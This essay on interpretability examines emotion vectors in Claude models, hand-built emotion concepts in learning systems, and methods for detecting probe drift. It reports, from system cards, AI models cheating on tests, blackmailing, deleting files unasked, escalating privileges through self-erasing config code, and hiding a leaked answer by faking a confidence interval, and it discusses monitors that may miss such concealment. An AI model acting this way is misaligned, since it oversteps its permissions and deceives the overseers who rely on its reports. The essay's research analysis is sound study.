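Khan and colleagues also removed the emotion vectors' whole subspace from the activations. The models' accuracy on tweets fell by more than 9 percentage points, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than 1. But the emotion subspace contained more of the activation, so removing it was a bigger change. When the researchers removed equal amounts of the activation, removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than removing a random one in the smaller model, and 1.1 points more in the larger. On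 film reviews, the difference was under 0.7 points in both models and could have been due to chance.

Emotion vectors can have a larger effect than random directions, but the direction fitted to plain sentiment had the largest effect in every case. A larger effect than random therefore doesn't prove that the model is using emotion.

### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a similar doubt about Claude. On the functional-emotion reading, the "desperate" vector represents a state that works like desperation and pushes the model towards extreme measures. Peiris's alternative is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options it has, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo an action. The emotion vectors would then capture only the part of that representation that people describe in emotional language.

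Researchers made the vectors from stories sorted by emotion word, a method that picks up any pattern that goes with the word. Stories about desperate characters are usually also about characters with few options left, and the method can't separate the two. If the model's behaviour depends on its options, "desperate" is a proxy, and steering with it will work only while desperation and a lack of options go together. The probes will also miss any feature of the situation that matches none of the 171 emotion words.

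Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, one for having few options and one for needing to hide something, and the "desperate" vector is (1, 0). A stuck assistant, with activation (4, 0), scores 4 on "desperate", while an assistant covering up a violation, with activation (0, 5), scores 0.

A little geometry shows why steering can't settle the matter. Suppose cheating depends on a situational direction c, and we push the activation by an amount α along the "desperate" direction u, where both directions have length 1. The activation then moves along c by

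α(c · u) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, the push has 60% of the effect of steering with c itself, even though the model doesn't use u as such. Khan and colleagues' results on film reviews are close to this pattern. The cleaned valence vector had similarities of 0.60 and 0.55 with the sentiment direction in the two models, and produced 67% and 52% of its effect. On tweets it produced 93% to 99% of the effect with similarities of about 0.7, so two directions can have almost the same influence without being the same.

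A proxy can still be useful. Changing the "desperate" score raised cheating from about 5% to 70%, so the vector must at least overlap with something that affects cheating. That's enough for monitoring or steering, provided the overlap holds in the situations where people use the vector.

If appraisal theorists are right, the two readings are also closer than they look. A model that represents "an important goal and no acceptable way to reach it" represents much of what "desperate" means, since few people would call someone with plenty of good options desperate. The more serious part of Peiris's argument is that emotion probes could miss some dangerous behaviour entirely.

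*Functional Emotion Without Character* sets a higher standard for saying a system has an emotion of its own, though a monitor doesn't have to meet it. The paper points out that emotion concepts can influence a model's output simply because the model uses them to predict text. Better evidence would be a structure that tracks the system's own operating history and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain.

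### Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

Peiris bases the case largely on the Mythos Preview system card, in which Anthropic reports both emotion scores and sparse autoencoder features, though often for different episodes. For the card's most surprising result, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It cut the sessions off just before the destructive action and had the model continue under steering.

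Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think and more likely to act destructively. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering with vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Without steering, scores for pleasant emotions were also higher before destructive actions than at similar points where the model paused to think. Calming a model is therefore not a reliable safety measure, even though it reduced blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5.

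Anthropic suggests that pleasant emotions encourage the model to act while unpleasant ones make it ruminate. Peiris objects that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism a personality trait, so their shared effect makes more sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. This is possible, but different causes often have the same effect.

The second group of findings comes from tasks that the model couldn't complete. Anthropic asked it to prove an inequality that has no proof. The "desperate" score rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped when it switched to proving a trivial special case. The score rose briefly when the model expressed doubt that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose near the end, as the model presented a final proof, which was wrong.

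People are often satisfied with work they wrongly believe is finished, so both readings predict the model's satisfaction with a wrong answer. Peiris, however, finds this satisfaction odd under the functional-emotion reading, because the model had achieved nothing.

Peiris's argument from visible signs is also weaker than it seems. Claude cheated more when steered towards "desperate" but showed no visible desperation, and Peiris thinks it would have if desperation were the cause. In the blackmail test, however, the same vector produced frantic reasoning, including the line "It's my only chance to survive". Writing a short program may leave less room for emotional language. Peiris later says that desperation steering changed the tone of the output and not the outcome, the reverse of what happened in the cheating tests.

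The results on task preferences give Peiris somewhat more support. Anthropic had four Claude models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and recorded emotion scores just before each model replied to a task. Preferred tasks tended to have higher arousal scores in all four models, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.43. Valence was at most weakly related to preference, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.22, and in Claude Opus 4.6 "enraged" was among the emotions that best predicted preference. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of engagement rather than positive emotion.

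This differs from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, where "blissful" was a good predictor, perhaps because those 64 activities ranged from pleasant conversations to fraud. In another version, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which tasks would be most helpful. "Desperate" had the highest correlation with its answers, at 0.48, probably because the users who most need help are often desperate. A high "desperate" score can accompany a task that the model picks as helpful, so a monitor shouldn't treat every such score as a warning.

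### The test that Peiris proposes

In the two episodes most important to this debate, earlier versions of Mythos Preview covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file, where the code would run with greater privileges and then erase itself. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task and used it, then widened its confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

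Anthropic analysed both episodes with sparse autoencoder features and with a tool that describes activations in words. Features for strategic manipulation, concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but the system card gives no emotion scores for either episode, and Peiris proposes measuring them. Emotion scores that change along with those features would support the functional-emotion reading, but if the scores stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, emotion probes are missing something that matters for safety.

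Anthropic could easily run two other checks. First, it could calculate the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors, as it did for the "unsafe and risky code" feature. The ten emotion vectors most similar to that feature all represented unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, although even the top three ("hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged") had similarities of only 0.13. Second, it could look for features related to cheating in the failed tasks and see whether they become active before the "desperate" score rises. Peiris also suggests running both kinds of probe on simulated wargames.

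No results appear to have been published for any of these tests. Flat emotion scores during a cover-up would be strong evidence against relying on emotion probes alone, but they wouldn't show that "desperate" is only a proxy when the model fails at a task. The order of events is also less informative than Peiris thinks. If a feature for "the tests keep failing" activates before desperation rises, that is consistent with failure leading to desperation, which then leads to cheating. The order would count against the functional-emotion reading only if a feature for the plan to cheat activated before any rise in desperation.

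Autoencoder features can have emotion labels as well as situation labels. In another Mythos Preview episode, the model couldn't delete some files because it had no tool for that, so it emptied them instead. One of the autoencoder features active at that moment was labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An emotion concept could therefore appear in the autoencoder features during a cover-up even if the emotion vectors didn't detect it.

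Steering could provide a more decisive test. Researchers could find a direction for "few options left" from stories whose characters are in that position but don't care. They could then split that direction into the part that lies along "desperate" and the remainder. If steering with the remainder alone increased cheating, and steering with the "desperate" part did not, the situational reading would have much better support.

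### Does "desperate" need a new name?

Some people go further than Peiris and argue that certain states have functions specific to AI, so human emotion words are the wrong labels for them. On this view, "desperate" before a reward hack means something like "pursuing a goal under tight constraints". Human desperation tends to impair judgement, but the steered assistant calmly found an efficient shortcut. The human word may lead readers to expect distress and panic that aren't there.

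Some emotion labels look strange when applied to an AI's work. When Sofroniew and colleagues examined text from Claude's training tasks, they found the "hysterical" vector active as the model repeatedly counted the words in an image and gave one "final" answer after another. An engineer would learn more from the label "compulsive rechecking", although the capital letters in the text make "hysterical" understandable.

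"Desperate" is a better test of the argument, because we can compare its proposed meaning with changes in its score. In the task of adding 100,000 numbers, the constraint was present from the start, but the score stayed fairly low during the first attempt. It rose as attempts failed, remained high while the assistant considered the shortcut, and fell when the tests passed. Mythos Preview's failed proof is stronger evidence. The score dropped once the model had settled on the trivial special case, although the model was still pursuing a goal under constraints and went on to try that approach 56 times. The difference was that it now believed it had a way to reach the goal.

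The score therefore seems to track the lack of a workable way forward, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "desperate" than to the proposed replacement. The same vector also responds to eviction notices and pleas for secrecy, a connection that an invented name would hide. Desperate people can be composed too, for example when carefully planning a robbery. And the model isn't always composed. When a broken tool returned nothing over 847 attempts, Mythos Preview wrote "This is getting desperate" in its code comments.

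There may still be a better label than "desperate", and it could be an ordinary word such as "stuck" or "trapped". Both are already on the list of 171 words, and they describe a situation as much as an emotion. If the "stuck" score rises as reliably before a reward hack as the "desperate" score does, and steering with it increases cheating as much, "stuck" would be the safer label because it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. Until someone makes that comparison, it's reasonable to keep "desperate" and add a short note that it appears to track an assistant having found no workable way to reach its goal.

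## Can emotion concepts be built into a learning system by hand?

It's hard to say what Claude's "desperate" pattern represents, partly because training produced the pattern before researchers named it. Programmers can instead define a concept before the system starts learning, by writing a formula for it, reserving part of a network for it, or supplying a fixed signal that teaches the system to recognise it. Nobody then has to search for the concept, because the programmers chose its definition and location. But the rest of the system keeps learning, which can change the situations that the label applies to.

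### Turning judgements into formulas

*The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 1988) sets out an appraisal theory that suits programmers well. The theory, known as the OCC model, sorts emotions by what a person is reacting to: an event, someone's responsibility for an event, or an object. Its definitions don't rely on bodily feelings, behaviour or facial expressions to tell emotions apart, so a program without a body could in principle apply them. In this model, fear is displeasure at the prospect of an undesirable event, and anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of the person who caused it.

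A very simplified program might use these rules:

fear: D < 0 and 0 < P < 1

anger: D < 0 and B > 0

D is how desirable the event is, P is how likely it is, and B is how blameworthy the person responsible is. Both rules apply while the housemate is attacking with a knife. Once the housemate laughs and drops the knife, an injury is no longer likely, and only the anger rule applies.

The program still needs to get D, P and B from somewhere. Reinforcement learning can supply some of them. In this kind of learning, an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that programmers define. The agent also learns the value of each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers that link emotions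 to quantities like these. For example, one formula for how relevant a situation is to the agent's goal is

relevance = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the agent's own estimate of its distance from the goal. At an estimated four steps, relevance is 0.2. If the agent then learns of a shortcut and lowers its estimate to one step, relevance rises to 0.5, although neither the agent nor the goal has moved.

Blame is much harder to compute. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, finds counterparts in reinforcement learning for most appraisals, but not for those about social norms or who is responsible. Some programmers have left blame out. In Kim and Kwon's system, which Moerland and colleagues describe, "anger" means that the agent is making no progress, which most people would call frustration.

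### Joy and distress as prediction errors

Broekens builds a theory of emotion on the temporal-difference error, the number that many reinforcement-learning agents use to correct their expectations. In simplified form, it is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(now) is the value it had learned for its situation, and V(next) is the value of the situation it has reached. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things turned out better than expected. Broekens labels it "joy" and labels a negative δ "distress".

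Suppose an agent expects a total reward of 2 from a task and receives a final reward of 5. Nothing follows the final reward, so V(next) is zero and the error is 5 − 2 = +3. The agent then adds some fraction of the error to its expectation. If that fraction is one half, repeating the task gives these results:

| Attempt | Expected | Received | Error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | +3 | Joy |
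| Second | 3.5 | 5 | +1.5 | Less joy |
| Third | 4.25 | 5 | +0.75 | Less still |
| After many more | 5 | 5 | 0 | Neither |
| Reward withdrawn | 5 | 0 | −5 | Distress |

The definition of joy stayed fixed, but the learned value it depends on changed, so the same reward of 5 first produced joy and later produced no emotion. If "joy" means "better than expected", the label is still valid. It would seem to have drifted to someone who thought it meant "this outcome is good" and checked it against rewarding events.

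Broekens considers the fading a strength of the theory, because people also get used to good things and are upset when those things stop. He argues that neither reward nor value could explain this. Someone who starts with nothing and wins half a million ends up with the same amount as someone who has a million and loses half of it, but the two feel very different.

"Fear" and "hope" apply the same error to imagined futures. An agent that has learned a model of its surroundings can simulate what might happen next, and fear is the negative error it anticipates. Suppose a cliff path has a value of 4 and the bottom of the cliff −6. With γ = 1 and no reward on the way down, an imagined fall produces an error of −10. If the agent weights this by a 10% chance of slipping, its fear is −1. After hours of safe walking, it may lower its estimate to 1%, which shrinks its fear to −0.1 even though the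 path is as dangerous as before.

Broekens and his colleagues simulated an agent walking along a slippery cliff. Its "fear" was stronger when the cliff was closer and when the agent simulated more possible futures, and weaker when the agent assumed more control over its own actions. These results resemble findings about people, including the effect of rumination. They also mean that an engineer could raise an agent's "fear" just by giving it more computing time to plan. Anyone comparing scores between two versions of the agent would need to know this.

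A single number can't distinguish between many emotions. An agent that expects to lose 10 and loses only 4 has an error of +6, which counts as joy even though most people would call it relief. Broekens treats relief as a special kind of joy, which requires the agent to remember what it had expected. He also warns that his labels shouldn't be taken literally, and says machines using them only simulate emotions, as a weather simulation only simulates rain.

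### One word, many formulas

Researchers can define an emotion label with a precise formula and still disagree about what the label means. Moerland and colleagues found very different definitions of "fear". Gadanho and Hallam linked it to pain from collisions, and Goerke to being low on energy and "homesick". Salichs and Malfaz used the worst value an agent had ever recorded for its situation. A robot running out of power far from home would count as afraid under Goerke's definition, but Gadanho and Hallam classified low energy as sadness.

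Many papers in the survey don't fully specify how they computed their emotions, so other researchers can't reproduce the labels. A few labels were also less hand-built than they seem. Williams and colleagues trained a navigation robot with two emotional units and named them only afterwards. One unit responded to progress and control and sped the robot up, so they called it "happy". The other responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down, so they called it "fear". These names need the same kinds of checks as Claude's emotion vectors.

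If programmers only display the result of a formula, it needn't affect performance at all. Some use it to change the agent's reward:

total reward = external reward + emotional reward

Hand-built emotion concepts can help an agent learn, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In two prominent systems that rewarded appraisals such as relevance, the emotional agent also had an estimate of its distance from the goal, which the ordinary agent lacked. Any improvement might have come from that estimate.

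### Networks that pass through named concepts

A formula requires quantities that the agent already has. For something like an image or a written message, programmers can instead supply labelled examples and make the network learn the concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this by dividing a network into two parts:

input x → concepts c → answer y

The first part, g, predicts the concepts from the input. The second part, f, computes the answer from those predictions alone. For example, a network that classifies emotional messages could first score "unpleasant", "someone else's fault" and "outcome known", and then use those scores to choose between "fear" and "anger". A person could change "outcome known" from 0 to 1 and see whether the answer switches to "anger".

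Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the correct concepts while g learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

loss = error in the answer + λ × (total error in the concepts)

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. At zero, the network is free to ignore the names altogether.

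Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The x-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors, and the severity grade runs from 0 to 3. The standard network was not trained on the concepts, so they used linear probes to look for them in it afterwards.

| Training | X-rays: error in grade | X-rays: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
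|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade the disease. On the birds, it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error. In both tasks, the built-in concepts were more accurate than the probes. This advantage might be smaller for emotions in a language model, which has to learn a lot about emotions anyway to predict text.

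The bird figures may also overstate how well the network recognises the concepts. The original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. A network could therefore predict "black wings" by recognising a crow, without looking at its wings. The same problem would arise if someone labelled every angry message "someone else's fault".

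### Leakage

A concept unit can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. Leakage can happen because the units usually output scores between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no.

In the emotional-message example, suppose someone else is at fault in every message, so the correct score for "someone else's fault" is always 1. The network could give angry messages 0.95 and frightened ones 0.75. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept would appear perfectly accurate. But the second part of the network could learn that 0.95 means anger and 0.75 means fear, and the unit would then carry hidden information about the answer.

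Joint training can reward this code. A common measure of error for a correct "yes" is −ln(p), where p is the score. Lowering the score from 0.95 to 0.75 increases the concept error from 0.05 to 0.29. If the code lets the network raise its confidence in the correct emotion from 0.5 to 0.95, the error in the answer falls from 0.69 to 0.05. The answer error therefore falls by 0.64 while the weighted concept error rises by 0.24λ, where λ is the weight on concept error, so the total falls even when λ is 1. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for their bird task.

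*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for leakage by giving each network only one concept. A jointly trained network had far lower error than a model given the concept's correct value, so it must have passed extra information through the concept's unit. Independently and sequentially trained networks did about as well as the model given the correct value. This suggests that leakage could have contributed to the joint network's advantage on birds, even though that network also had the lowest concept error.

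Leakage improves accuracy most when the named concepts leave out something important. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes an artificial dataset in which the correct concepts predict the answer 74.5% of the time, while a network that sees the full input is right 99.3% of the time. A bottleneck that scored above 74.5% would have to be using information beyond the concepts. An emotion bottleneck with no unit for "urgency" might similarly encode urgency in its "desperate" unit.

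Correcting the concepts by hand can reveal a bad label. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten x-ray concepts with their correct values, the error in the grade fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint network with λ at 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly less accurate. The second part of that network wasn't using the units according to their names, even though the names were right.

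Independent training is the safest choice if the labels matter most. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) concludes that it keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the second part of the model learns from correct concepts and must then use imperfect predictions. Sequential training avoids that mismatch and still reduces leakage.

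All three methods need people to label the concepts in thousands of examples. Some newer systems avoid this by having a language model propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, score them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the concepts are then only as reliable as CLIP. An emotion bottleneck trained on another model's labels would likewise learn fear as that model labels it.

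### Giving each concept its own axis

A bottleneck throws away everything that the named concepts don't capture. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, keep the other information but reserve a direction for each concept. Their method has two steps:

ψ(h) = W(h − μ)

score for concept j = q(j) · ψ(h)

The first step, called whitening, subtracts the average activation μ and multiplies by a matrix W that removes correlations and gives every direction the same amount of variation. The second step rotates the result so that examples of concept j score as high as possible along their own axis, q(j), with all axes at right angles to each other.

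For example, each activation might consist of two numbers, both averaging zero, with the first varying ten times as much as the second. If frightening texts are at (10, 1) and angry ones at (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Whitening divides the first number by ten so that both vary equally. The texts are then at (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so the second step can put fear on one axis and anger on the other.

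Training alternates between the network and the axes. After every 20 batches of ordinary training data, the method adjusts the axes using a separate set of labelled examples, to keep up with changes in the network. Chen and colleagues added this method to four scene-recognition networks, with one extra pass through the data, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In a network with seven concepts, the average similarity between examples of different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in a standard network.

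Giving a concept its own axis doesn't guarantee that the axis represents that concept. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, the images with the highest "airplane" scores mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. At that layer, a picture of a blue bed scored higher on "airplane" than on "bed". At the 16th layer, the top images did show airplanes. A "fear" axis in an early layer of a language model might similarly give high scores to text about dark corridors and pounding hearts, whether or not anyone is afraid.

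The remaining axes have no names, and the network can use them to encode anything, including additional information about fear. A low score on the "fear" axis therefore wouldn't prove that the network had no other representation of fear.

### Innate signals that keep teaching

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of how the brain connects emotions to ideas it hasn't learned yet. The magazine Asterisk illustrates the problem with a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The scientist feels ashamed, and Byrnes thinks this reaction comes largely from old, mostly fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. But evolution couldn't have built a concept of "important scientist" into those circuits, or specified in advance which neurons would come to represent it.

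Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system builds a model of the world from experience. The steering system stays mostly the same and produces innate signals, such as those for crying, goosebumps or fleeing a predator. Between them are perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular innate signal from whatever is active in the world-model.

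Laughter is one of his most developed examples. He thinks an innate circuit makes a baby laugh at mild signs of danger when the baby is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor learns which patterns in the world-model come before laughter. As the child's world-model grows, those patterns can include awkward silences and jokes, which the original circuit could not recognise.

A simple predictor might work like this:

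p = w · h

w ← w + α(s − p)h

where h is the activity in the world-model, w is the predictor's weights, p is its prediction, s is the innate signal, and α is the learning rate. If h represents a snarling dog and a fright follows, s is 1 and the weights move towards that pattern.

Labeling each predictor by the innate reaction it predicts gives the label a fixed reference point outside the learned representation. A predictor is correctly labeled "about to be frightened" because it predicts a particular innate reaction, whichever patterns it uses. Engineers who built such a system would know what each predictor was for without interpreting the world-model.

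The objection is that the predictors must be adjusted as the learned concepts change. Suppose the world-model represents a snarling dog as (1, 0), and the fright predictor has learned the weights (1, 0). Further learning then changes the snarling dog's representation to (0, 1) and a friendly dog's to (1, 0). The predictor now gives the snarling dog 0 and the friendly one 1. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, one fright from a snarling dog and one pleasant meeting with a friendly dog change the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The predictor then gives both dogs 0.5, which is an improvement but doesn't distinguish between them.

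Whether the label stays accurate depends on how often the innate signal arrives compared with how fast the world-model changes. Tickling happens often enough to correct a laughter predictor, but an animal may meet a predator only a few times in its life. Other signals may be available only briefly. Young geese imprint on a parent soon after hatching, and if that signal then stopped, nothing would later correct their predictor. A predictor could perhaps keep learning from its own most confident answers, which might help it follow a gradual change but could also reinforce its mistakes.

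The full theory has a similar risk, because the steering system can use the predictors' outputs when it produces its signals. If a wrong prediction of danger sets off a fright, the fright seems to confirm the prediction. Preventing this would require an independent check, such as whether anything harmful followed.

According to Asterisk, the theory is far from validated in its details, but there is some support for its general outline. An unusually large share of the cell types in a mouse's brain are in areas Byrnes assigns to the steering system, and fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send different teaching signals. These findings make it plausible that brains have many specialised innate signals, but they don't show that predictors can keep up with a rapidly changing AI system.

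### What each design holds in place

| Design | What people fix | What can still change | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | The calculation | The learned values and world-model that feed it | None is necessary if people only read the result |
| Concept bottleneck | The names and labelled examples | What else the scores carry | None on x-rays; 2.4 to 6.8 points more error on birds |
| Concept whitening | One axis for each name, and labelled examples | What the axis detects, and everything on the other axes | Less than one point of accuracy |
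| Innate signals | The signal that each predictor learns | The world-model and the predictors' weights | Not measured |

A strict bottleneck is the only one of these designs that forces all information through the named concepts. It would not work for a general language model, because 171 emotion scores don't carry enough information for tasks such as writing code. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel that lets other information bypass the concepts, but this weakens the label because the side channel can also carry the concept. If someone lowered the "fear" score, the network could still use information about fear from the side channel.

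For a coding assistant, a formula or fixed signal tied to events is more practical. A programmer could define "stuck" as ten failed attempts in a row and train a predictor to anticipate it, whereas the researchers who studied Claude had to infer what its "desperate" vector was tracking. The test results would keep correcting the predictor even if the model's internal representations changed. But the label would cover only failures that the tests can detect. It would miss an executive pleading for secrecy, which activated Claude's "desperate" vector without anyone having to define such a case.

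## How can one tell that a label has drifted?

Suppose a model's average "fear" score on a set of frightening stories is 1, and after more training it is 0.77 on the same stories. The simplest explanation is that the model now represents the fear in them less strongly. Another is that the "fear" direction has rotated slightly, and the model represents as much fear as before along the new direction. The concept may also have come to cover different cases, for example still burglars but no longer bad medical news.

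Only a rotation or a change in coverage counts as label drift. If the fear has weakened, the label is still valid and the lower score correctly describes the model.

### The same score from two different changes

To tell weakening from rotation, researchers can compare a frozen label, which keeps the same probe throughout training, with a refitted label, whose probe they fit again on the current checkpoint. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the frightening stories have an average activation of (1, 0) before training, measured from the average of all the stories. The "fear" direction is therefore (1, 0). Training could then produce either of these results:

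| Average activation after training | Frozen score | Refitted direction | Refitted score | Similarity of old and new directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated: (0.77, 0.64) | 0.77 | (0.77, 0.64) | 1 | 0.77 |
| Weakened: (0.77, 0) | 0.77 | (1, 0) | 0.77 | 1 |

The rotated activation still has a length of 1 but has turned by 40 degrees, and the cosine of 40° is about 0.77. Someone with only the frozen label couldn't tell these results apart. For directions that come from a difference of means, the two labels' average scores on the stories have a simple relationship:

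frozen score = refitted score × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the old and new directions. Both changes can also happen together. If fear weakened by 10% and rotated by 31 degrees, the frozen score would be 0.9 × 0.86, which is again 0.77.

This only works if both checkpoints process the same texts. If each checkpoint wrote its own replies, a lower "fear" score might just mean that the newer one writes more calmly. The scores also need to be relative to each checkpoint's own average. If training moved every activation by (−0.23, 0), the frozen score for the frightening stories would fall by 0.23 to 0.77, but the scores for tax forms and recipes would fall by the same amount.

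### What different comparisons can detect

Researchers can compare two checkpoints in at least four ways. The table shows what we would expect if only one kind of change had occurred. Every comparison except the one with new cases uses the original stories.

| Comparison | Fear weakens | Only "fear" rotates | All emotions rotate together | "Fear" covers different cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of old and new directions | Stays at 1 | Falls | Falls | Stays at 1 |
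| Accuracy of frozen and refitted labels | Both stay the same or fall together | Frozen label does worse, if the rotation is large | Frozen label does worse, if the rotation is large | Both stay the same |
| Similarities between emotions | Stay the same | Some change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Refitted label's agreement with readers on new cases | Falls only if fear becomes very faint | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

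### Cosines between old and new directions

The most direct test for rotation is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

cos θ = (v_old · v_new) / (‖v_old‖ ‖v_new‖)

Comparing directions by cosine makes sense only if each number in an activation plays roughly the same role at both checkpoints. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them, so the numbers usually keep much the same roles. Cosines mean little between separately trained models, such as Ministral and Qwen, because the numbers in their activations don't have matching roles. Cosines can't be calculated at all between activations of different lengths, such as those of the three Gemma 2 models in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), which contain 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 numbers.

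Checkpoints from the same run can also diverge. Barez and colleagues note that feature directions keep drifting for a while after their meanings are established. They also describe experiments in which researchers repeatedly restarted training from a saved checkpoint, with different random noise each time. Early restarts could lead to quite different solutions. After later restarts, researchers could usually blend two models' weights in any proportion with almost no loss of performance, which suggests that corresponding parts of the models still did the same jobs. Cosines are therefore probably easier to interpret between late checkpoints than between early ones.

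The direction that represents a concept can rotate far during training while a newly fitted probe still detects the concept easily. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems. Nabi used 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions to find the direction in each model that separates reasoning from factual recall. Across 28 layers, the two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees. But a probe fitted to the new model still separated the maths problems from the factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00.

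The refitted probe may have reached that perfect score by detecting mathematical vocabulary rather than reasoning. A classifier that used only the words in each question had an AUROC of 0.99.

It's also unclear how much of the rotation was specific to reasoning. Nabi measured how far activations moved in general, using a formula that needs no labels:

drift = 1 − average of cos(h_old(x), h_new(x))

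Here h_old(x) and h_new(x) are the activations for the same text x at the two checkpoints. Drift averaged 0.24 and reached 0.51 in the last layer, so the model's activations had moved a lot overall. Calculating the same cosine for unrelated distinctions, such as French and English text, could show whether "fear" had moved more than everything else. If those directions had turned just as far, the change would not be specific to fear, although a frozen "fear" label could still be out of date.

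A frozen label can still work when the cosine is low. In the toy model, suppose the rotated frightening stories are at (0.77, 0.64) and calm ones are at (−0.77, −0.64). The frozen label gives them 0.77 and −0.77, so it still separates them perfectly. Nabi tested each direction only on its own checkpoint, so we don't know how well the old direction would have worked on the new model.

The old and new directions should come from the same texts and the same fitting method. Otherwise the direction could change even if the model hadn't, as Noël found when only the wording of the prompts varied.

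*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) separates rotation from changes in size and spread. It describes a concept by the region that contains its examples, which has a central axis, an angular spread around that axis, and a range of activation lengths. It measures rotation as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the old and new axes. In the toy model, the rotated fear would have a rotation of 0.23 and the same length as before, while the weakened fear would be shorter but not rotated. The method can also detect when frightening texts become more scattered around the same axis, which comparing averages would miss.

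One weakness is that Tang and colleagues fit the region using only examples of the concept, so it may also contain much other text. For 43 categories of word meaning in one Qwen model, the regions contained 94% of new examples on average. But in tests with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, only about 57% of the texts inside a region belonged to the category, compared with 50% expected by chance. Such a region could rotate because the model had changed how it represents text in general.

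### Accuracy of frozen and refitted labels

For anyone who relies on a frozen label, the practical question is whether it still sorts texts correctly. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measures this with

ΔAUC = AUC(frozen probe, new model) − AUC(frozen probe, old model)

on the same held-out texts (AUC is another name for AUROC). Duan studied safety probes, such as those for harmful requests and private information, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and any score below 0.70 as a failure. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the models still represented the distinctions, but in directions that the frozen probes no longer matched.

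Adding a refitted probe splits the loss into two parts:

total loss = (old accuracy − refitted accuracy) + (refitted accuracy − frozen accuracy)

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares frozen and refitted probes on a model undergoing reinforcement learning on code. The probes identified which item a prompt had paired with a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probes' accuracy fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 loss, leaving 0.072 unrecovered.

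Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from lost information. Information that a refitted probe fails to recover might still be in the model, for example at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. A refitted probe can also do badly because it has too few training examples.

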